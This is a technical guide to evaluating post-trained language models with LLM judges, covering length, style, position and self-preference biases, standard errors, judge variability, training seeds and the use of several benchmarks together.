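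Whether a judge's preference for length is an error depends on what the score should measure. Some preference for length helps the judge predict which response people will pick. But people's votes are also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because few readers check every claim that a longer response adds.

Some cases are clear errors by either standard. When asked whether a tweet was offensive, one model wrote almost 600 words. GPT-4 Turbo preferred this to a much shorter baseline response, but people preferred the shorter one.

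### Are newer judges less biased towards length?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They conclude that length bias has become much smaller, at least with the one comparison prompt they used. But they only measured existing responses and didn't lengthen any to see whether the verdict changed. If longer responses were even slightly better on average, a good judge should have shown some correlation.

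Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a much stronger association. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers accounted for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. They haven't finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments, so the longer answers may have deserved some of this advantage.

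They also cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long responses still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions, which usefulness can't explain. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that one of its four judges, Skywork, showed no length bias.

A researcher can check whether length explains a training method's gain by prompting the untrained model to write answers as long, on average, as the trained model's. The judge then scores the untrained model's standard responses, its longer responses and the trained model's responses.

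Suppose the original model scores 40%, the same model prompted to write longer responses scores 52%, and the trained model scores 54%. The prompt alone produced 12 of the 14 points, so the training may have done little besides lengthen the responses. If the prompted model had scored 42%, length would be a poor explanation for the gain. This comparison works for all five judged tests.

### Style

A style bias is a preference for how a response looks or sounds, beyond any help the presentation gives the reader. Headings, lists, bold text, technical vocabulary and a confident tone can all trigger it.

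In Scale AI's votes, people also preferred responses with more markdown. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, and correcting for markdown moved it from ninth place to fifth. Users saw the formatted text, but a judge usually receives the raw asterisks and number signs, so a judge that prefers markdown is rewarding a pattern in the text rather than a page that is easier to scan.

Asking a model to change its style, as in the Arena-Hard experiment, is a weak test of this bias, because the new responses may also be worse. A better test is to edit one trait of an existing response without changing its content.

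*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a collection of such tests, JudgeBiasBench. For each type of bias, it starts from 500 instructions, each with two responses and a human preference between them. It then changes a trait that shouldn't matter, without changing how well the response does the task. The traits include attractive formatting and "concreteness", meaning specific numbers and complex terms. For every bias except length, it also controls the responses' lengths, since formatted responses are often longer.

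A confident tone is harder to isolate, because hedges often carry meaning. Changing "this may be a sprain" to "this is a sprain" makes a stronger claim, which could be dangerous in medicine. A fair test would make only edits that change little besides the tone, such as replacing "I think you might want to save a copy first" with "Save a copy first".

It is easy to check whether formatting affects the judge's choices. A short script can remove the headings, bold text and list markers from 100 of the trained model's responses. The judge then compares each plain copy with its original, in both orders. Both versions have the same words, so a win rate far from 50% shows that the judge responds to formatting.

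Favouring a formatted answer isn't always a mistake, since a recipe is easier to follow as a list. Adding the same factual error to the plain and formatted copies of an answer helps show whether formatting hides mistakes. The judge compares each faulty copy with a correct plain one. If the faulty plain copies win 5 of 100 comparisons and the faulty formatted copies win 20, the formatting is distracting the judge from the content.

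For WritingBench, HealthBench and EQ-Bench 3's rubric score, the judge can grade the formatted and plain copies separately. This check should exclude WritingBench prompts that ask for a particular format, because formatting is part of the task there.

### Position

A judge has a position bias if it favours a response for appearing first or second. Judging the same pair again with the order swapped can reveal this bias, because a judge that picks whichever response comes first both times has chosen different winners for the same pair.

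Norman and colleagues measured how often each judge chose the answer in one position and compared that share with 50%. The share for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the official judge for Arena-Hard's hard prompts, differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points. The difference was 5.3 points for GPT-4.1, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would also be perfectly repeatable.

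Position bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found only 4.7 points of bias in GPT-4o mini on ordinary chat questions. But on one set of long responses, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that the same model contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. For summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that the open model GPT-OSS-120B reversed its verdict on 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 53%.

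A judge can also favour the second response. *BayesJudge* (2026) identifies 908 pairs of summaries for which Claude Haiku 4.5's answers depended on the order in which the summaries appeared. In both orders, it chose whichever summary came second for 794 of the pairs, and whichever came first for only one.

Random noise can also reverse a verdict, but only up to a point. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show why. Suppose that a judge prefers one response and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. The chance that it names different winners in two attempts is

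R = 2p(1 − p)

This is 32% when p is 0.8, and it can't exceed 50%. Now suppose that the judge ignores the content and picks the first response with probability q. It names different winners if it picks the first position twice or the second position twice:

R = q² + (1 − q)²

This is at least 50% and approaches 100% as q approaches 1, so a reversal rate above 50% is a sign of position bias.

Awuni and colleagues ran 9,312 comparisons with four open model families as judges. Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, Yi 1.5 on 53.4%, Llama 3.1 on 47.3% and Qwen 2.5 on 42.1%. Gemma's rate matches the second formula's result for a judge that picks the first response 88% of the time. The rates for Llama and Qwen could come from noise, a milder position bias or both.

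### What averaging doesn't repair

Averaging the verdicts from both orders stops a model from benefiting from its position. But if the verdict flips when the order is swapped, the pair becomes a tie, so any real preference the judge had on that pair is lost.

Suppose a judge compares a model's responses from before and after training, and its verdict reverses on 60% of the pairs when the order of the responses is swapped. The trained version wins 70% of the other pairs. Its win rate is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.7 = 58%. The average correctly favours the trained version but makes the improvement look small. Another judge with fewer reversals could show a much larger gain from the same responses.

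Reporting the reversal rate next to the win rate is better than dropping the reversed pairs, because the remaining pairs are probably the easier ones, where the two responses differ more. If the reversal rate is above 50%, it is better to choose another judge.

AlpacaEval randomises the order of the two answers, which spreads position bias across both models but doesn't show which verdicts depend on the order. A researcher can measure this by having the judge compare a sample of the pairs again in the opposite order.

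Tests that grade one response at a time can also have a position bias, because the scoring scale has an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges favour certain positions in a list of possible scores, and that the favoured position differs between judges. Rotating the list evened out the scores. It also clearly improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, compared with grading the same number of times in the usual order. The improvement was mostly for the most biased judges. A researcher can check a WritingBench judge by regrading a sample of responses with the score bands listed from 9–10 down to 1–2.

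### Self-preference

A judge that ranks its own response first may be biased, or its response may be the best. Counting how often judges pick their own responses doesn't distinguish these cases.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* by comparing responses of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval instructions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated responses as equal in quality if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

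Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own response, in both orders. A choice counted as self-preference only if the model picked itself both times. The researchers also measured how often the model consistently picked a designated response when other models had written both, and subtracted this baseline:

self-preference = share for its own responses − share for designated responses by others

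For LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Meituan, the difference was 74.1 − 43.4 = 30.7 percentage points. Judges also picked the better response in 100 pairs with a gap of at least 2.5 points, to test whether they could recognise quality at all.

| Judge | Recognised the clearly better response | Picked its own | Baseline | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
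| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 85% | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured themselves, and nine significantly favoured others. Stronger judges weren't reliably fairer. Of the 13 that recognised the better response at least 80% of the time, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three were close to neutral. The models that wrote the best responses weren't consistently neutral either.

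The formula doesn't fully support Yang and colleagues' claim that subtracting the baseline also removes general preferences for a style. The formula counts every pair of other models' responses in both directions, so the baseline is half the share of those pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that prefers short lists and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The measure also depends on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini to identify equal responses. On deliberately difficult cases, those scores agreed with human experts' groupings for 79.8% of pairs.

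### The same answer under different judges

Ansari and colleagues kept each medical answer fixed and changed the judge. They measured a model's bias toward its own answer by taking the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer and subtracting the rank the model gave it. If the others ranked the answer fifth on average and the model ranked it third, the bias is two places.

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Qwen's answers were the weakest of the eight, so it rarely ranked itself first, and a count of wins would have missed its bias.

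The judges saw the answers without the writers' names. Showing the names lowered the bias slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding them does little to prevent it. The judges probably respond to familiar wording or ideas about what a good answer contains.

These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that many models favour other models. The models, tasks and measures all differed between the studies, so a judge's bias on one test is a poor guide to its bias on another.

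*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found less self-preference with rubrics than in pairwise comparisons. On HealthBench, GPT-5 still overrated itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to a majority vote of five judges, after adjusting for its general strictness. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were especially vulnerable to this bias.

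Even objective criteria didn't prevent the bias. When the criteria were programming tests that code either passes or fails, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. This was partly because its own mistakes were harder to detect, but the ratio remained between 7 and 15 for most levels of difficulty.

### Family preference and training data

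A judge can also favour related models. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, each judge graded responses from another model in its family, but never its own. Qwen judges gave Qwen responses 62.0% support, while judges from the other families gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Judges need to be compared on the same responses, because a judge that splits its support evenly can still favour its own family. Yi judges gave Yi responses about half their support, but the other judges gave those responses only 42.1%. Yi judges therefore favoured Yi by as much as Qwen judges favoured Qwen.

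Familiarity may explain much of this effect. Token by token, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the effect.

A judge's constant preference for its own family largely cancels out when comparing a model before and after training. The preference becomes a problem when the training data come from the judge's family, because the trained model may then write more like the judge. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that judges can favour models trained on text the judges generated.

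To check whether a judge favours its own family, a researcher can have several judges directly compare the model's responses from before and after training. Suppose the training data came from Claude, and the trained version wins 64% of comparisons with a Claude judge, 56% with a Gemini judge and 54% with a DeepSeek judge. The Claude judge's result is 9 points above the other two judges' average of 55%, which is the safer estimate if neither of those judges is related to the tested model.

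Using several judges for the final score also helps. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Yang and colleagues instead had the judge pick the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response with the most picks won. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

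### Safeguards in the five judged tests

Self-preference is the least controlled of these biases. AlpacaEval's original judge and baseline are both GPT-4 Turbo, so self-preference would lower the win rate of most tested models. Training a model on GPT-4 Turbo's responses could reduce that disadvantage, and the higher win rate could be mistaken for better quality. Arena-Hard's default judge comes from the same company as the baseline for the hard prompts, but its official judge doesn't.

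| Test | Length | Style | Position | Self-preference | Main bias still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Regression | None | Random order, one verdict per pair | None | Style and self-preference |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | Style control | Style control for headings, bold text and lists | Both orders | Official judge and baseline from different companies | Tone, and preference for models related to the judge |
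| WritingBench | None | None | One response at a time, but a fixed order of score bands | None | Length, style and self-preference |
| EQ-Bench 3 | Truncation for the Elo score, none for the rubric score | None | Two comparisons per scenario for the Elo score | None | Style, especially a warm tone, and self-preference |
| HealthBench | Penalty above 2,000 characters in OpenAI's current scoring | Specific yes-or-no criteria, no correction | One response at a time | Criteria from physicians, but a single judge | Self-preference |

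## Deciding whether a score difference is larger than the noise

Suppose a model's AlpacaEval win rate rises from 50% to 52% after training. The training may have helped, or the two points may be chance. A judge's preference for length or style pushes scores in a consistent direction, but noise can move them either way. It has four sources:

- the prompts, because another set of equally good prompts would give a different score
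- the model's responses, which vary from one attempt to the next
- the judge, which may give a different verdict on the same responses
- the training run, because its random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples

### Standard errors

The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the researcher repeated the test with new prompts. If each item is an independent win or loss, the formula is

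standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of items won and n is the number of items. For AlpacaEval at 50%, this is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

| Test | Items | Score | Standard error | 95% interval | Gain needed between two separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 50% | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 4.9 |
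| Arena-Hard | 500 | 50% | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 6.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 60% | 3.5 | ±6.8 | 9.7 |
| EQ-Bench 3, one win or loss per scenario | 45 | 50% | 7.5 | ±14.6 | 20.7 |

The last column is larger than the interval because both scores contain noise. If training had no effect, a difference that large would occur less than 5% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that the formula tends to overstate the error when a test awards partial credit, such as AlpacaEval's 0.8 of a win. The general method divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n, and it also works for WritingBench and HealthBench.

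Only independent items count towards n. Arena-Hard produces 1,000 verdicts, two for each of 500 pairs of responses, so n is 500. Counting all 1,000 would give a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 2.2. WritingBench's five marks for each response are not independent either. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

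### Comparing two versions item by item

The table's last column assumes that one version of the model might have had an easier set of prompts. In a before-and-after comparison, both versions answer the same prompts, so a paired comparison can remove much of this noise. The researcher subtracts the "before" score from the "after" score on each item, then calculates the standard error of those differences:

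paired standard error = (standard deviation of the differences) / √n

Suppose a model answers 100 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly before training and 112 afterwards, a gain of 6.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 5.0 points and an interval from −3.7 to +15.9, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

The item results show that, after training, the model got 18 questions right that it had missed before and missed 6 that it had gotten right. The other 174 results didn't change, so their differences are zero. The paired standard error is 2.4 points, and the interval runs from +1.3 to +10.8. The same responses now give reasonable evidence of an improvement.

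Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this effect on many pairs of models. On most tests, the paired standard error of the difference about equalled the standard error of one model's score. As a rough guide, a gain therefore must be about twice the standard error in the table, or 3.5 points for AlpacaEval and 4.4 for Arena-Hard. Wang's data all came from tests with right and wrong answers, so the guide may be less accurate for judged tests.

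AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate comes from a regression, so subtracting two versions' item scores isn't enough to estimate the noise in the difference between their win rates. Bootstrapping, which Arena-Hard also uses, can estimate it as long as both versions are scored on the same random samples of instructions.

### Several responses to each prompt

The standard error from a single run already includes randomness in the responses and the judge, because both affect the item scores. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces the standard error, but not to zero.

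Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Averaging two answers per question instead of using one reduces the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

For a test with 198 questions, Miller calculates the smallest true difference that a paired comparison would detect 80% of the time. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers that difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The paper appears to miscalculate one of the variances. Its assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8 points, which is a similar reduction.

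Wang found a larger benefit on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. Without pairing or averaging, two scores had to differ by 11 points to exceed the noise. Either method alone lowered this to 8 points, and both together lowered it to between 2 and 4. Similar models tend to do badly on the same problems, so after pairing, most of the remaining noise came from variation in the responses.

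Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, even though this would take less computation. Each question would then always count as right or always count as wrong, depending on which result the model usually gets. The score would depend more on which questions are in the test, and it would describe the model at a setting people may not use.

### Why 45 empathy scenarios need repeated runs

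Each EQ-Bench 3 scenario contributes more than 2% of the total score, so if a model happens to score 20 points lower on one scenario, its average falls by 0.4 points.

Suppose the change in rubric score after training has a standard deviation of 10 points across the 45 scenarios, and 80% of its variance comes from randomness in the responses and the judge. One run of each version gives a standard error of 10/√45 = 1.5 points, so a gain has to be about 3 points to be distinguishable from noise. Averaging five runs of each version lowers the standard error to 0.9 points and the gain needed to about 1.8 points.

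Further runs help less and less, and they can't show how the model would do on scenarios outside the 45 tested. The interval is also approximate, because the usual calculation works best with more than about 100 items.

### Running the same judge 17 times

Yorke measured how much Arena-Hard's results depend on the judge when the responses stay the same. GPT-4.1 judged GPT-4.1 mini's stored responses to the 500 hard prompts in version 2.0 against the usual o3-mini baseline.

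Yorke combined three choices into eight sets of judge instructions:

- the criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a version that put accuracy first
- the judge either explained its reasoning before the verdict or gave the verdict alone
- the prompt either had no task description or described the task as coding assistance

Yorke ran the default instructions three times and each of the other seven sets twice. All 17 runs took place on one day in October 2026 and used the same version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. For the total score, the five possible verdicts are evenly spaced from 0 to 100. Each prompt counts as a win, a loss or a tie, based on the average of its two verdicts.

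The three default runs gave GPT-4.1 mini 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 points. The total moved by only about a point, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between one run and another. Most of these changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards the baseline.

| Judge instructions | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Excess in points |
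|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | – | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Verdict alone | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Verdict alone, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, verdict alone | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
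| All three changes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

Some outcomes would change even if the instructions stayed the same, so the last column subtracts the average test-retest disagreement of the two sets. For the verdict alone, the result is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 points.

Asking the judge for only a verdict lowered the total by 4.09 points, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The verdict-only instructions also left out the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and corrects mistakes, so the missing explanation may not be the cause. The outcomes were very repeatable, but the study doesn't show whether they were more accurate.

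Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results had the same outcome in all 17 runs. Most of the changes came from close comparisons. When Yorke reran the default instructions, 43.4% of the prompts that had been exact ties changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. Yorke chose two models that were almost equal on this test, so models further apart would probably show fewer changes. But versions of a model from before and after brief training may well be this close.

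A one-point change in score can still change a model's rank. Yorke scored the three default runs with Arena-Hard's own method and compared them with published results for 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Its rank varied this much because several models scored within about two points of it. Someone who reported only the second run could have claimed a gain of four places.

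Single verdicts are much less reliable than the total. When Yorke ran both submissions to one programming problem on the three examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and the baseline's passed them all. In an earlier run, the default judge had given GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win, and a repeat three months later reversed that verdict. A reliable list of the prompts on which training helped therefore requires grading the responses several times.

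### Other judges at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a judge should always choose its most probable token. However, companies process many users' requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. This probably explains why a judge's output can still vary, but neither Yorke nor Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested it directly.

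Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard 0.1. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most consistent. Yorke's figure is higher because it compares more closely matched models and each outcome combines two verdicts. The written reasoning may also have added variation.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about 5% of verdicts changed, but all ten runs agreed on which models beat the baseline. Four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the rankings were still too small to be statistically significant. Ayyagari attributes this mostly to the limited number of prompts, which rerunning the judge can't fix. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns to measure a judge's consistency.

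Rerunning a judge reduces random variation, but a judge that misunderstands a task will usually misunderstand it again. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B judge difficult pairs of responses. A single vote agreed with the reference answers 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five votes agreed 48.2% of the time.

### What changes when a paper uses another judge

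Many papers replace a test's standard judge because it is expensive or no longer available. In May 2026, Yorke replaced the Arena-Hard judge but kept the default instructions and the same stored responses.

| Replacement for GPT-4.1 | Change in total score | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.18 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.97 | 35.0% |

Repeating the grading with GPT-4.1 in August changed about 20% of outcomes, far fewer than either replacement judge changed. Yorke ran each replacement only once, with somewhat different software settings, so the table's results reflect the whole grading setup as well as the judge.

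The result for Claude shows why scores from papers that use different judges shouldn't be put in one table. Suppose one paper reports 53 points for its training method with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and another reports 51 for a different method with Claude as the judge. If Claude would have scored the first method four points lower than GPT-4.1 did, as it did with GPT-4.1 mini, the first method would get 49 and trail by two points instead of leading by two.

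The totals for Gemini almost match for one pair of models, but more than a third of the outcomes behind them differ. The same replacement could raise or lower the score of a model with different strengths and weaknesses by several points, so a researcher can't assume that Gemini and GPT-4.1 are interchangeable.

The two judges in *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* differed even more on the same responses.

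| Test | Model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 38.5 | 22.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen3-8B, trained | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | 50.2 | 37.3 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | Qwen3-8B, trained | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| WritingBench | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 57.8 | 64.4 |
| WritingBench | Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.3 | 72.6 |

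On WritingBench, the untrained model scores 64.4 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the trained model scores 64.3 with DeepSeek as the judge. Comparing these two scores would suggest that the training had no effect, although the score rises clearly under each judge. On AlpacaEval, mixing judges in this way could make the untrained 8B model look slightly better than the 32B model.

No fixed correction would solve this problem, because the difference between the judges varies by benchmark and by model. GPT-4.1 gave the untrained model lower scores than DeepSeek did on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but higher ones on WritingBench. On AlpacaEval, the judges differed by 16 points on the untrained model and agreed exactly on the trained one, so the gain from training is 28.6 points with DeepSeek and 44.4 with GPT-4.1. The size of the gain on EQ-Bench 3 also depends on the judge.

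A different judge can also reverse a ranking. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models with good reason to expect a particular winner in each. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the expected model won every run for 12 of the pairs, but only 8 of the 15 expected results held with every judge that compared the pair.

Regrading the old responses with the new judge avoids these problems. If the old responses are missing, the earlier model has to answer the prompts again. Another paper's results can still show whether its training method improved on the starting model, as scored by that paper's judge.

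### The random seed of the training run

Testing one trained model more thoroughly doesn't show whether the same training method would work as well again. A different random seed changes the order of the training examples and sometimes the starting values of newly added parameters, so the finished model behaves differently across the whole test. The standard errors above don't include this variation between training runs.

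How much the seed changes scores varies between projects. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeating one training method with different seeds moved scores by roughly twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error on its 1,000-item test. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each setup, and in the most extreme case a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Training made the models more harmful in every case, so the direction of its effect was much more certain than the size.

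Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, found less variation. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on medical questions with three seeds, and the scores on their main medical test had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points at the peak. Scores varied more on HealthBench. They trained their other models only once and treated differences of less than one point as ties.

Three training runs are much better than one, but they still leave a wide interval. Suppose they produce gains of 2, 4 and 6 points. The average gain is 4, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to +9, because three results are too few to estimate the spread well. With five runs and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about +1.5 to +6.5.

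Choosing the best run after seeing the scores would make this noise look like an improvement. Choosing the best checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, has the same effect. Rezaei and colleagues reported each run at the checkpoint that scored highest on their main test, which probably raised their scores on that test slightly. They used the same checkpoint for HealthBench rather than choosing the one that scored best on it, so the HealthBench score is less prone to this problem.

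### What to report

Published standard errors are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors from typical language model evaluations were 40% to 60% too low. *A Calibrated Instrument* checks its analysis by comparing two sets of responses from the same model. If the analysis finds a clear "improvement" between them, something is wrong with the analysis.

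The examples in this checklist describe an invented Arena-Hard result.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and version | The exact model, its settings and any change to the instructions | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, temperature 0, default instructions |
| Unreadable verdicts | How many there were and how the software counted them | 3 of 1,000, both verdicts on those prompts left out |
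| Repeats | The number of responses per prompt and of judge runs, with the test-retest disagreement | 3 responses per prompt, 5 judge runs, 19% of outcomes changed |
| Interval | The paired difference, its 95% interval and the number of independent items | +4.2 points (+1.0 to +7.4), 497 prompts |
| Response lengths | The average before and after training | 410 and 455 tokens |
| Training seeds | The result of every run, and how the researcher chose the checkpoint | Gains of 3.1, 4.0, 4.2, 4.6 and 5.1 points, final checkpoint each time |

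## Testing a training method on all six

A carefully measured gain on one test doesn't show what else the training changed. The method may have damaged a skill that the test doesn't cover, taught the model to suit one judge, or helped only with prompts like those in the training data.

### Why one test is not enough

When Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to imitate good answers, its GPQA Diamond score fell by almost 13 points while its scores rose on five of the study's six judged tests. Its WritingBench score rose by 10.1 points, but its score on another writing test, CreativeWriting-V3, fell by 4.3. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the changes were +10.3 and −7.3. More than 80% of WritingBench's prompts fall outside literature and art, so its average can rise while a model's stories get worse. Averaging over several tests can also hide losses, as the 14B model's average over all eight tests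 in the study rose by 2.3 points.

Researchers often use the same judge for several tests, so a model that has learned that judge's preferences may improve on all five judged tests.

A method may also help mainly with prompts like the ones used in training. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 500 others. Its method, which keeps writing new criteria during training, beat training with a fixed rubric by 6.2 points on those 500 conversations, but by only 0.8 points on LLMEval-Med, a separate Chinese-language medical test. The change of language may explain part of the smaller gain.

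| Possible failure | Which results would reveal it | What could still hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of knowledge or reasoning | GPQA Diamond falls | The loss is outside science |
| Longer answers that are no better | Raw AlpacaEval and HealthBench scores rise, but the corrected scores barely move | The correction is too weak |
| Fitting one judge's preferences | The gain shrinks with a judge from another model family | Both judges share the preference |
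| Help only near the training data | The test closest to that data rises and the others don't | The training data resemble several tests |
| Worse handling of personal conflicts | EQ-Bench 3 falls, especially on role-plays | The judge rewards visible signs of empathy |
| Loss of essential safety advice | HealthBench Consensus falls | The error is outside its 34 criteria |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard overlap the most of the six. Both compare a model's responses to single requests with a baseline model's, and both correct for length, so gains on both are weaker evidence than gains on two unrelated tests. If a researcher can run only one of them, the better choice is the one where the model scores closer to 50% before training.

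WritingBench and HealthBench cover different subjects, but both can reward a response for including more. EQ-Bench 3 and GPQA Diamond overlap the least with the other tests.

### What recent studies test

Hou and colleagues use four of the six tests. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses three, and *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses two. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses altered versions of three.

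| Study | General requests | Writing | Empathy | Science | Health | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WritingBench, CreativeWriting-V3 | – | GPQA Diamond, ResearchQA | HealthBench, LLMEval-Med, MedQA | – |
| Peng and colleagues | Arena-Hard 2.0 | – | EQ-Bench 3 | GPQA Diamond | – | Mathematics, following instructions, long conversations |
| *ARES* | – | WritingBench | – | – | HealthBench | General knowledge, mathematics, programming, following instructions |
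| *PostTrainBench* | – | Creative prompts from Arena-Hard 2.0 | – | Main GPQA set | 245 easier HealthBench conversations | Mathematics, programming, function calling |

None of these four sets includes AlpacaEval. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* uses it with Arena-Hard and WritingBench, and adds tests of mathematics, programming and science.

One row of scores may come from several models. Hou and colleagues (RISE-RL) and Guan and colleagues both report results from a separate model for each field. To find a training method's side effects, researchers have to run all six tests on the same trained model.

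*PostTrainBench* gives an extreme example of narrow training. It asked AI agents to post-train small models for one test at a time, with ten hours on a single graphics processor. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, which means writing commands that other software can run. Google's post-trained version scored 67%. But across all seven tests, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' versions, even though the agents had the advantage of training a new model for each test while each developer's model had to take all of them.

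The study also shows how a gain on a test with an answer key can mislead. Before post-training, the models averaged 8.5% on the main GPQA set, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often didn't answer in the required format. When the prompt included worked examples, the same models scored 22.6% without post-training. The highest average any agent reached was 28.0%, so most of the improvement over 8.5% could come from learning the format.

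### Judged scores beside fixed answers

Peng and colleagues trained smaller models on reasoning that was written after the answer was known. They had a strong model answer 100,000 requests from Chatbot Arena. Another model then read each request with its answer and wrote reasoning that could lead to that answer.

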